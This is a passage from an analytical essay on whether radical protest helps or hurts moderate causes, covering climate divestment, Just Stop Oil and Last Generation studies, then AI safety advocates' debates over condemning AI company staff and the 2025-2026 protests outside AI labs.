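The researchers first measured how often newspapers mentioned McKibben, 350.org and divestment. They then looked for signs that people were discussing divestment without its original advocates. Finally, they examined what happened to other ideas in the debate.

Before the second half of 2012, issues associated with liberals and conservatives were about equally central to the climate change debate, and divestment was at its edge. During 2012 and 2013, divestment and the liberal issues both moved sharply towards the centre. They lost ground from late 2014 to mid-2015 but remained more central than at the start. The University of Michigan press release *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that liberal issues' scores rose by 97% on average and the carbon tax's by 134%.

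The argument for divestment also changed as it spread. In The Conversation, Schifeling and Hoffman describe how McKibben's moral charge led to talk of "stranded assets", meaning oil, gas and coal reserves that companies may never be able to sell. The business press discussed these as a financial risk, as did the governor of the Bank of England. Investors and insurers who would have ignored a student campaigner had reason to listen to a warning about their money. Luttrell and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since practical arguments worked better than moral ones on people who did not already see the issue as moral.

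In the same data, Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change, had much less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that her argument was too far from mainstream opinion for anyone to translate it into terms that businesses would use. The lesson is plausible, but it rests on one success and one failure.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to McKibben. The researchers had no similar debate without a figure like him for comparison. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in October 2012, three months after his article, and could also have drawn attention to carbon taxes and divestment. Severe weather was among the issues that moved towards the centre. McKibben may have made the financial argument famous, but analysts had made it before him, and his article used figures from *Unburnable Carbon*, a 2011 report by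 the London think tank Carbon Tracker.

An idea can also become more central in the news without more people agreeing with it. Newspapers can mention a carbon tax more often because politicians are attacking it. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual because denying the problem was the standard conservative position, and that the study ended before the 2016 election changed American politics.

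This result partly conflicts with the laboratory findings. Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands did not make moderates more popular, but here a radical demand, pursued with fairly mild tactics, seems to have helped moderate policies. The studies measured different things, and a policy can get more coverage without the group behind it gaining support. According to Grandy and Hiatt, who study the radical flank effect in business, Schifeling and Hoffman's is one of the few studies of campaigns against companies.

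### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Just Stop Oil was a British group that demanded an end to new oil, gas and coal projects. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew about the plan beforehand and arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample just before and just after the protests. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second.

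In a preregistered study published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, the researchers examined whether the blockade affected opinion of Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate environmental organisation. Average scores on all four measures rose.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
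| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

An increase alone would be weak evidence of the blockade's effect, because the United Nations climate conference COP27, which opened in Egypt on 6 November, was also in the news. The researchers therefore compared people within the sample. Those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose the most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. For each extra point of awareness, identification rose by 0.14 points and support by 0.09.

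These effects are small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which would account for a rise of about 0.03 points in identification and 0.02 in support, or roughly a third of each increase in the table. The rest must have come from something else, such as the conference.

Even that third may not be due to the blockade. Everyone in the survey could have heard about it, so there was no control group. Someone who followed the news closely that week might have learned more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth because of reports from Egypt. The researchers reply that greater interest in the climate should also have raised support for climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to that support. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The first survey also asked about both groups, which may have made the contrast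 between them more obvious than it is in everyday life.

The study found a link between hearing about the protest and having a warmer view of Friends of the Earth, but it can't establish that one caused the other. Social Change Lab's director nevertheless described the link as causal in Big Issue.

The policy result is less encouraging for the protesters. The questions, listed in *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, covered home insulation and ending new oil and gas licences, which was Just Stop Oil's own demand. Support rose overall, but not more among people who had become more aware of the group. If anything it rose less, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, support seemed to rise among those who already identified with Friends of the Earth and fall among those who didn't. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared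 different people, but not when they looked at how each person changed.

The main analysis used awareness of Just Stop Oil, not approval of it. In a separate 2023 survey, only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters doing so.

Researchers in France also tested whether extreme protests help moderates, this time with a control group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered survey experiment on 8,001 people, which found no evidence that learning about extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group.

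### Three years of headlines

The 16% figure comes from *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), which used newspaper coverage and opinion polls to test critics' long-standing claim that the group's methods were counterproductive. The study covers the group up to March 2025, when it announced that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won its demand for a ban on new licences.

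The group got far more coverage than older organisations such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Some of that coverage reached people who might otherwise have read little about the climate. In July 2023, when activists disrupted Wimbledon and other events, 427 articles in the sports pages mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157 in recent years.

Most of the coverage was hostile, however, and concerned disorder and crime more than oil. About a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on the group between March 2023 and March 2025 used the word "eco-zealots". Over time, reporters also gave the activists less chance to explain themselves. In April 2022, 19 of 27 articles in the left-leaning *Guardian* clearly stated the group's demand, but in June 2023 only 2 of 34 did.

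In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people (7%) could describe fairly accurately what it wanted. The sample was small and not representative, but the gap is large enough to weaken the case for stunts that depend on reaching a large audience.

Journalists wrote more about oil and gas licences when Just Stop Oil was in the news. The number of articles on licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August. But the Conservative government was attacking the Labour Party over the same issue, so the increase can't all be credited to the protesters. Coverage of licences also did not rise in the months when Just Stop Oil got the most attention.

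In May 2023, polls showed more people supporting a ban on new licences than opposing it. By July more opposed it, but by February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again. Most of the movement came from Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments about energy security, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for. But one minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", so the government also used the group's unpopularity to argue for the licences, an attack it could not have made without the protests.

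Concern about climate change stayed high throughout, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept its ban on new licences. The researchers conclude that Just Stop Oil did not shift opinion on climate policy in either direction, and that nobody can say whether the parties would have acted differently without it.

They are less sure about the group's effect on the right to protest. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter laws, and in 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to four or five years in prison. The public favoured stricter laws before the group became known. In February 2022, 63% supported making it a crime to use tactics such as blocking roads. In 2023 only 29% thought prison was a suitable punishment for nonviolent disruption in general, but in a 2024 poll most people approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil members. Dislike of the group may have made people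 accept penalties they would reject in principle.

### Last Generation and Fridays for Future

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage of the radical climate group Last Generation affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future in Germany. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* draws on 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets, four on the left and four on the right. The language model GPT-4-Turbo rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future. On samples that people also rated, its ratings agreed with the majority human rating about as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

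The researchers compared what followed coverage of Last Generation with what followed coverage of Fridays for Future. This accounted for the effects of ordinary climate protest, but it also means that a "positive" result could occur without any rise in support.

When outlets had written a lot about Fridays for Future in the previous 30 days, their new articles were less favourable to it. When they had written a lot about Last Generation, the tone stayed about the same. The moderates seem to have suffered from overexposure, which coverage of the radicals spared them.

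Readers' reactions depended on the outlet's political leaning. In comments at left-leaning outlets, the odds of a more favourable view of Fridays for Future rose by 7% for every ten recent articles about Last Generation and fell by 10% for every ten about Fridays for Future. At right-leaning outlets, the odds fell by 5% after coverage of Last Generation and rose by 4% after coverage of Fridays for Future.

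As articles about Last Generation accumulated over the whole period, they brought Fridays for Future no lasting advantage in the news. In comments at left-leaning outlets, every hundred articles about Last Generation were associated with 7% growth in support, compared with 14% for every hundred articles about Fridays for Future.

Mayrhofer and colleagues also tested whether anger drove these effects. Articles and comments about Last Generation were much angrier than those about Fridays for Future. Angry coverage predicted less favourable articles about Fridays for Future and slightly more favourable comments, whichever group the coverage was about.

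The researchers note that most studies finding harm from disruptive protest were laboratory experiments with invented groups, while studies of real groups more often found no harm or some benefit. They suggest that experiments capture a first reaction, which may fade as people get used to a group. That would explain why some harm disappears, but in their own data a gain disappeared as well.

People who comment on news sites are unusually interested in politics. A few outlets supplied most of the comments, and some comments may have come from automated accounts. The results are therefore better evidence of how committed readers argue about climate protest than of how the German public feels about it.

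## AI safety advocates and the engineers they criticise

People who warn that AI could kill everyone often know the engineers they criticise, whereas the protesters who blocked the M25 had no connection with the drivers they stopped. The two groups read the same forums, have friends in common, and in many cases share the same fear. Some of the engineers joined AI companies because they hoped to make the technology safer. Advocates therefore disagree about how to treat people they may meet socially, as well as about what to tell the public.

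### A quarrel within one community

Much of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, post on LessWrong alongside people who want governments to stop those companies' main research.

One EA Forum user cited a survey of the forum's readers in which 13% said nobody should ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Another 26% wanted some kind of immediate pause, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to speed up development.

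People also change sides while staying in the same circle. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) thanked Tamay Besiroglu for feedback on how to explain the dangers of AI. By 2025 Besiroglu was a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and was responding to people who warned of those dangers. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world."

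These ties could make condemnation more effective. One LessWrong commenter argued that moral stigma works only on a captive audience, because everyone else can ignore it. An engineer can't ignore her housemates as easily as an oil executive can ignore a student campaigner. The same ties also give critics a chance to persuade her in private, which they may lose if they accuse her in public.

### Stating the danger plainly

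In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2025, Nate Soares urged people who fear AI to say so. Soares leads MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously when a speaker treats it as obvious, and that they see the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful when the speaker sounds ashamed of it.

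Soares used "cowardice" to mean a fault in what people say, not how they say it. By his definition, someone who fears extinction but talks to a politician only about terrorists using chatbots is being cowardly, however forcefully they speak. He accepted that arrogance annoys people and can cause a backlash.

In the comments, Soares gave examples of what he wanted people to say. One was that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky". Another was for people inside the companies, who could say that nobody should be allowed to race but that they had joined because they expected to do better than the next person. Neither example blames the listener, so Soares was asking people to be frank about the danger, not to moralise or be rude.

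Soares's evidence came from politicians and from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak openly, but their boldest claim was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Before the book came out, Soares and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time.

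This is some evidence that officials will listen to blunt warnings, though people who agree to read a book about extinction may be unusually open to them. It reveals little about engineers. Soares reported that most of the people he approached who work in AI declined to comment. Another LessWrong commenter thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved, in which case timid advocates might have been received just as well.

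Soares also described a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor then vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both views.

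### The case for calling developers evil

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Soares's post, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that advocates needed to talk plainly about risk and also to have "the moral courage to label other people evil when they're doing evil things". He meant engineers, chief executives and most of those who work on safety at AI companies. He wanted people to ostracise them as "traitors to our species", and later to offer them redemption if they left, blew the whistle and joined the opposition.

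Miller's main reason was credibility. He wrote that you would denounce anyone who threatened your children, so advocates who say AI companies endanger every child but stay friendly with the staff look as if they don't believe their own warnings. Chu and colleagues' pandemic experiment offers limited support for this, since some students seemed to take a doctor's insults as a sign that the danger was serious.

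Miller also thought that milder methods had failed. For a decade, advocates had talked politely with developers and taken jobs at AI companies to influence them from within, while the companies moved faster and paid more. He concluded that high salaries were leading people to ignore their consciences, and that they should be blamed individually. He suspected that advocates avoided criticising them because they were friends, or the same kind of clever, unconventional people.

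The last suspicion may well be true of some advocates. But polite persuasion's failure to stop AI development doesn't show that condemnation would do better. And nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the polite critics.

Soares did not endorse the proposal. As moderator, he said it was relevant to ask whether fear of awkwardness stops people from calling something evil when they believe it is. But he thought that debating whether AI company staff are evil would make the discussion controversial, and he encouraged readers to resist doing so.

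### Condemning the work but not the person

Several commenters accepted much of Miller's moral judgement but objected to calling people "evil". One proposed telling an engineer "The work you're doing is evil", but never that she was evil herself. He thought that attacking her character would escalate the conflict, leave her no way to change her views gradually, and make negotiation between groups harder.

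The same commenter thought it acceptable to tell someone who ignores expert warnings that he is "being a disgusting creep", but not that he is one. An engineer who was told this might not notice the difference.

Another commenter had protested outside AI companies and thought most of their employees were contributing to the worst atrocity in history. He still would not call them evil, because many might behave decently in another job. He also worried about being wrong, since a critic who persuades others to shun someone unjustly can't undo the harm just by apologising. Miller replied that the commenter was saying the same thing more gently.

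Their disagreement was therefore not over how serious the charge should be. Accusing someone of taking part in an atrocity is at least as grave as calling him a bad person, but he can respond to the first charge by stopping.

A third commenter preferred to describe the companies as "committing a great atrocity" because he found it more accurate and thought talk of evil made people reason less clearly. Calling the companies evil and accusing them of an atrocity are both moral criticisms, so either could lower people's motivation to improve, as moral criticism did in Rösler and colleagues' research.

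### How AI company staff responded

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, joined the discussion as one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise. "I doubt this tactic will be effective," he wrote, adding that the thread did not motivate him to interact with people who held such views. By then, some commenters had discussed whether Adolf Eichmann was evil, and one had hinted that careerists at AI companies resembled him. Barak, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent.

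He was sympathetic to the cause. He said that he took the risk seriously, read the forum to hear other opinions, and had pre-ordered Soares's book. He kept replying in the thread and told one critic that he was happy to have a constructive debate, but he would not accept comparisons with Nazis. His comments show that one sympathetic target withdrew some goodwill after an extreme insult. They don't show how he would have taken a severe charge without the insult.

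Barak also said that radicals often set back their own causes, and mentioned that the American political analyst David Shor had faced criticism for making that point about the civil rights era. Shor had shared Wasow's study, which is stronger evidence that violence sets back a cause than that radical opinions or harsh words do.

An Anthropic employee who helps make its models more capable gave a fuller defence. The employee believed this work reduced the overall risk of catastrophe, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%. The employee said most people at AI companies ranged from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to highly principled ones, and that anyone who had met them would think critics who called them evil were being dishonest. But the employee thought it fair to blame people for specific failures, such as breaking a promise or hiding their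 real beliefs to win favour.

Another commenter replied that people are responsible for harm they did not foresee, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud owes something to the customers it cheated. The Anthropic employee then agreed that critics could reasonably accuse many staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this might be their main moral failing.

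In this exchange, one of the people being criticised accepted a serious moral charge about conduct but rejected one about character. This was only one person, who had chosen to spend time on a forum full of critics, and it is easier to agree that colleagues may be negligent than to resign. But the exchange suggests that at least some staff can accept moral criticism when it is put in terms they recognise.

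### Earlier campaigns of stigma

In his best-known argument, Miller credits moral stigma with helping to end slavery and advance women's and gay rights, and with making chemical weapons and landmines unacceptable. He says laws alone don't work well, because police and soldiers will enforce a ban against rich and determined opponents only if they believe it is right.

The argument is plausible for laws. But stigma can attach to a weapon, a practice, a company, a leader or an ordinary employee, and Miller's examples don't all support stigmatising employees. Campaigners against landmines and chemical weapons mostly wanted governments to give up the weapons. One of Miller's critics on LessWrong argued that campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels had targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, and barely attacked researchers. If so, those campaigns offer little evidence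 of what attacking researchers would do.

He gave two examples. Many physicists shunned Edward Teller, but mainly for testifying against their colleague Robert Oppenheimer rather than for championing the hydrogen bomb. Constance Lytton, a British campaigner for women's votes, described the police and prison guards who opposed her movement as good people and blamed their leaders.

Anti-vivisectionists, whom Miller also cites, did attack individual scientists. In 1903 the London physiologist William Bayliss won a libel case against a leading campaigner who had accused him of operating on a dog without proper anaesthetic. The campaign may have helped to tighten the rules, but shaming scientists did not end animal experiments, which continue in Britain under licence.

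The Quakers are a better precedent for Miller, because their reformers did hold ordinary slaveholders responsible. But the Yearly Meeting could expel members who refused to comply. AI safety advocates have no comparable membership to revoke, so an engineer they shun keeps her job and the respect of her colleagues.

Miller's critic thought that stigma becomes powerful only after most people already agree. Before then, an accusation makes onlookers choose between thinking badly of the accused and thinking badly of the accuser, and they usually side against an unfamiliar movement. He gave militant vegans as an example. Another commenter pointed out that vegans accuse nearly everyone who hears them, whereas critics of AI developers accuse only a few people. This is a good reply, because most people have no reason to feel judged by critics of AI companies the way meat eaters feel judged by vegetarians.

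Miller added that the public was already on his side. In one poll cited in the discussion, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. But people can support safety measures without thinking that the engineers are wicked. Similarly, far more people supported Just Stop Oil's central demand than approved of the group.

### Whether enmity itself adds to the danger

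The mathematician Andrew Critch thinks hostile rhetoric makes a catastrophe more likely. He once worked at MIRI and has spent much of his career trying to reduce the risk of human extinction. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he called for more empathy and for less vilification of OpenAI. He set out a more general objection in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (March 2026).

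He distinguished conflict from enmity. People in conflict may still look for a deal that suits both sides, but enemies generally don't. If two groups believe that each must destroy the other to get what it wants, they are more likely to try. Someone who keeps telling them they are enemies can therefore help make it true, even if she believes what she says.

Critch said some forms of this behaviour are worse than others. In his view, if someone asks you privately whether two leaders hate each other, you can decline to answer. Telling colleagues of both leaders that the two hate each other is worse, and telling one of the leaders in a widely read post is worst. As a public example, he cited a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

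That example concerns powerful people, not engineers, and Critch offered no measurements. His argument resembles the familiar bargaining problem in which each side arms because it expects the other to attack. It gives advocates a reason for restraint that the experiments on persuasion don't, because a remark might win over every onlooker and still make it harder for the companies and the government to cooperate.

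His critics replied that hostility can be one-sided. If AI companies already disregard the public's interests, people who stay friendly are at a disadvantage, and becoming hostile may give the companies a reason to negotiate. ACT UP's protest at the FDA may have worked this way. But its members had proposals the agency could accept, whereas an advocate who wants a company to stop its main work has less to bargain with.

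Another critic worried that avoiding talk of enmity would distort the truth. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be on bad terms, and that policy planners who assume the two will cooperate need to know this. Critics of a field can meet this objection by reporting hostility where it affects a plan and leaving out the insults.

The commenters argued most about whether to liken AI developers to murderers. One warned that such language drove away researchers who might otherwise change their minds. Another suggested that people called murderers may stop trying to behave well, and recommended describing the harmful act without labelling the person. Nobody offered evidence for either effect among AI researchers, though the first is consistent with Barak's reaction.

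The person who had made the comparison answered that he was not talking to researchers, because if one resigned, the company would hire someone nearly as good. He wanted laws to stop them all. On this view, the public's reaction matters much more than the engineers' feelings. Others had persuaded him in earlier discussions that the word "murderer" was inappropriate, so he had stopped using it, and he now changed his analogy again to avoid confusion.

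His argument about replacements is weaker for the most senior researchers, whom companies can't easily replace, and for anyone who could give regulators inside information. He also assumes that companies have no influence on which laws pass. If lawmakers consult AI experts before they act, experts who feel insulted could make a law harder to pass.

### Quarrels over safety staff

The most bitter disputes are about people who join AI companies to make AI safer. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, wrote in a farewell post on the EA Forum that she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. She said staff could still contact her to reveal wrongdoing or get help leaving.

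Elmore thought that safety staff made the companies look respectable and gave their friends an excuse not to oppose them. On the forums, Agrippa doubted in *Agrippa's Shortform* that most effective altruists who joined AI companies planning to move into safety work ever did, but did not count how many had. Others pointed to research done in the name of safety. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop a way of training models on human feedback, which was important to the success of ChatGPT.

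Advocates disagree about how far to extend the blame. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, criticised Anthropic and effective altruism's close ties to it. He also said the movement had probably done more good than harm on AI risk, though he was very unsure.

Elmore's post offended some of her supporters. One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier writing, told her it was unwise to dismiss people like him. Another donor agreed that some effective altruists were making AI more dangerous and should stop, but thought it unfair to blame them all. Dasch and colleagues found a similar reaction among committed environmentalists.

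A third reader thought Elmore might be right. He suspected that people avoid criticising friends at AI companies because they fear the social consequences, not because they have weighed the arguments. Elmore's decision made it socially harder to stay silent, which could lead some people to speak up and others to avoid her. Nobody has measured whether losing friends makes AI company staff more likely to resign or merely leaves them with friends who approve of their work.

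### What has changed researchers' minds

No published experiment has compared how engineers at AI companies respond to moral condemnation and to a milder message. A few studies and one long personal account cover AI researchers more broadly, but they deal with warnings rather than condemnation.

In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 authors from leading machine learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI risk. Participants preferred technical material by people in their own field. A series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best, and a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did worst. In comments, participants objected to philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

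These results are now mainly of historical interest. The participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each text and how informative they found it, but nobody checked whether a text had changed their minds. The texts also differed in both author and content, so either could explain the ratings. Steinhardt barely mentioned catastrophe until the last of his four posts, so readers may have liked his posts partly because they contained less to disagree with. One reader of the results suggested showing people the same text under different authors' names, which would have separated the effect of the author from that of the content.

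Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students in Europe. They were more open to the subject than he had expected, but disliked alarmism. The conversations went better when he began with a technical problem, such as how to understand what a model is doing, and raised the risk of extinction perhaps half an hour later. The academics also responded better to "there are plausible arguments" than to "we're all gonna die".

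Soares would probably object that this approach hides the speaker's real concern, but many of Hobbhahn's conversations did reach it. The two men were also addressing different people. Soares was trying to persuade officials, who can act on a warning without understanding the mathematics, while Hobbhahn was talking to specialists who expected to be able to check each step.

He had limited success. Even academics who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, because they needed publications in an established field. More often they looked for a way to describe their current research as safety research. He started out trying to recruit people and ended up mainly explaining the problem and suggesting small steps. He later wrote that lawmakers, journalists and others had become much more receptive, though he guessed that fewer than one in ten changed their actions.

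The only randomised test is in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, then rated the statements again. One text was a warning by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. A third warned about other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article that avoided mentioning extinction.

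Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts did not differ reliably. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. One participant dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Barnett and colleagues made a similar complaint about the warnings their company receives, saying there was no standard argument for them to answer.

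The test was too small to show much. Only 87 people reached the final questions, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, far more than a few minutes' reading is likely to produce. Just 16% of the participants, fewer than 20 people, worked in industry, and none of the texts blamed them.

Field's other results show more clearly whom a critic would be addressing. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Researchers who knew less of the safety literature were less worried. Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism, though people who were already worried may have read more of it.

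Moral criticism probably works best on people who already accept the standard they have broken. Most participants in Field's study seem to accept that researchers should care about catastrophe. Far fewer would accept that building advanced AI is wrong, and someone who thinks AGI is decades away has no reason to feel guilty about hastening it. A critic might therefore get further by blaming an engineer for ignoring a known safety problem than for working on advanced AI.

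Progress in AI may have changed more minds than any argument. Hobbhahn's conversations became easier over the years as models improved, although he noted that he had also become more practised and senior. The academics who took him seriously tended to expect AI to transform society soon. Field cites a large survey in which ChatGPT's release markedly changed researchers' views of progress towards human-level AI. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, researchers were more sympathetic if they had five years' experience or less, or had already thought a lot about very capable AI. Many of these answers are several years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

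### One accusation in four versions

In this invented example, an engineer at an AI company is about to train a new model, and a campaigner from outside the company accuses her. Each row of the table differs from the row above in one way.

| What changes | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Campaigner | "You are a bad person for training this model, because nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives." |
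| Object: the act, not the person | Campaigner | "Training this model is wrong, because nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives." |
| Grounds: technical, not moral | Campaigner | "Training this model is wrong, because no test can show that people will be able to control it." |
| Speaker | Engineer on the same team | The same words |

The first change keeps the full moral charge but drops the judgement of the engineer's character. According to the research that Liang and colleagues reviewed, outsiders get a better hearing when they describe behaviour instead of traits, and the Anthropic employee on LessWrong drew the same distinction. The engineer may still feel judged, since she is the one training the model. The campaigner loses little unless he needs a villain to interest a reporter.

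With the second change, the engineer can argue about facts. She might say that her team has tests for this, and the campaigner would have to know why they are inadequate. Hobbhahn's experience suggests that many researchers would prefer this conversation. But if she already thinks of AI as a moral matter, Luttrell and colleagues' results suggest that the appeal to other people's lives would move her more. If the campaigner's real objection is that nobody has the right to take the risk, he has left it out, and would have to raise it again if a good enough test appeared.

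The third change should make the engineer more willing to listen, because her colleague is an insider and knows which tests the team has run. But unlike the campaigner, he depends on her employer for his salary, so he may keep the objection to himself. Staff at several AI companies have dealt with this by signing letters together. If he takes his objection to a newspaper instead, Elder and colleagues' results suggest he will lose much of his advantage with the team.

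## Protests, violence and staff dissent at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

While advocates argued online about whether to call AI developers evil, a few activists took their accusations to the developers. From September 2025, hunger strikers and marchers protested outside the offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public letter asking for ways to slow AI down, and that September one researcher's resignation made international news. The protests came before this dissent, but the staff who explained their reasons talked about AI, not the protesters.

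### Four protest groups

The four best-known groups want different things and use different methods.

| Group | What it demands | How it protests |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause on the most dangerous AI systems until their builders can prove them safe | Legal marches, leafleting and lobbying |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence | Nonviolent civil disobedience, including blockades |
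| Stop the AI Race | A public promise from each major company's chief executive to pause if all the others do | Marches and daily protests outside offices |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies with power to decide AI policy | Marches and interruptions of industry events |

PauseAI does not let its members break the law, and Stop AI came partly from activists who disagreed with this rule. The journalist Farahn Morgan reports in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) that Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, moved to San Francisco after meeting, through PauseAI, another activist who shared his enthusiasm for the direct action that the group forbade.

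Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded the British group Pull the Plug, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* On its *About Us* page, Pull the Plug denies being "anti-AI" and objects to a few American companies controlling the technology.

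Most of these critics are outsiders to the companies, but some have ties to the AI field. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, is a deep learning engineer. Pull the Plug's organisers say their main backer, who is anonymous, works in the AI industry.

### Hunger strikes and a lockdown

In early September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and began a hunger strike. He called on the company's "management, directors and employees" to end "their reckless actions which are harming our society". He also delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

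A few days later Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. According to *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025), he wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too.

The two hunger strikers had different messages. Reichstadter moralised and blamed ordinary employees as well as their bosses. Trazzi blamed nobody in his demand, and Hassabis could have agreed to it without stopping any work that day. Neither company responded to either man. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, while a fellow striker, Denys Sheremet, carried on. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, and ended by condemning a "malignant conspiracy"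 against the human race.

The strikes did attract reporters from Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi said that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that campaigners have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". In January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so," which Stop the AI Race quotes on its website. His answer is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it came four months later, and nothing links it to the strike.

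In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told headquarters staff to shelter in place because of an alleged threat by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI had been blocking OpenAI's doors, and to employees it was now also a possible danger to their lives, whatever its other members intended.

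### Marches in London and San Francisco

The marches of 2026 were small but growing. On 28 February, more than 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to a PauseAI press release (2026). PauseAI's protest there the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. On 21 March, Trazzi led nearly 200 people from Anthropic to OpenAI and then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, who had been urging advocates to speak out, addressed the crowd.

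About 400 people marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in San Francisco on 11 July. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Trazzi led them in chanting expletives about Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yet the same month he told the Los Angeles Times (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*) that the problem was "not the companies themselves being evil" but competition between them.

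Trazzi was therefore uncivil about two executives but declined to condemn their companies. John Woolman did the reverse, making severe criticisms courteously. An employee who heard only the chants would not have learned that Trazzi thought her company was trapped in a race.

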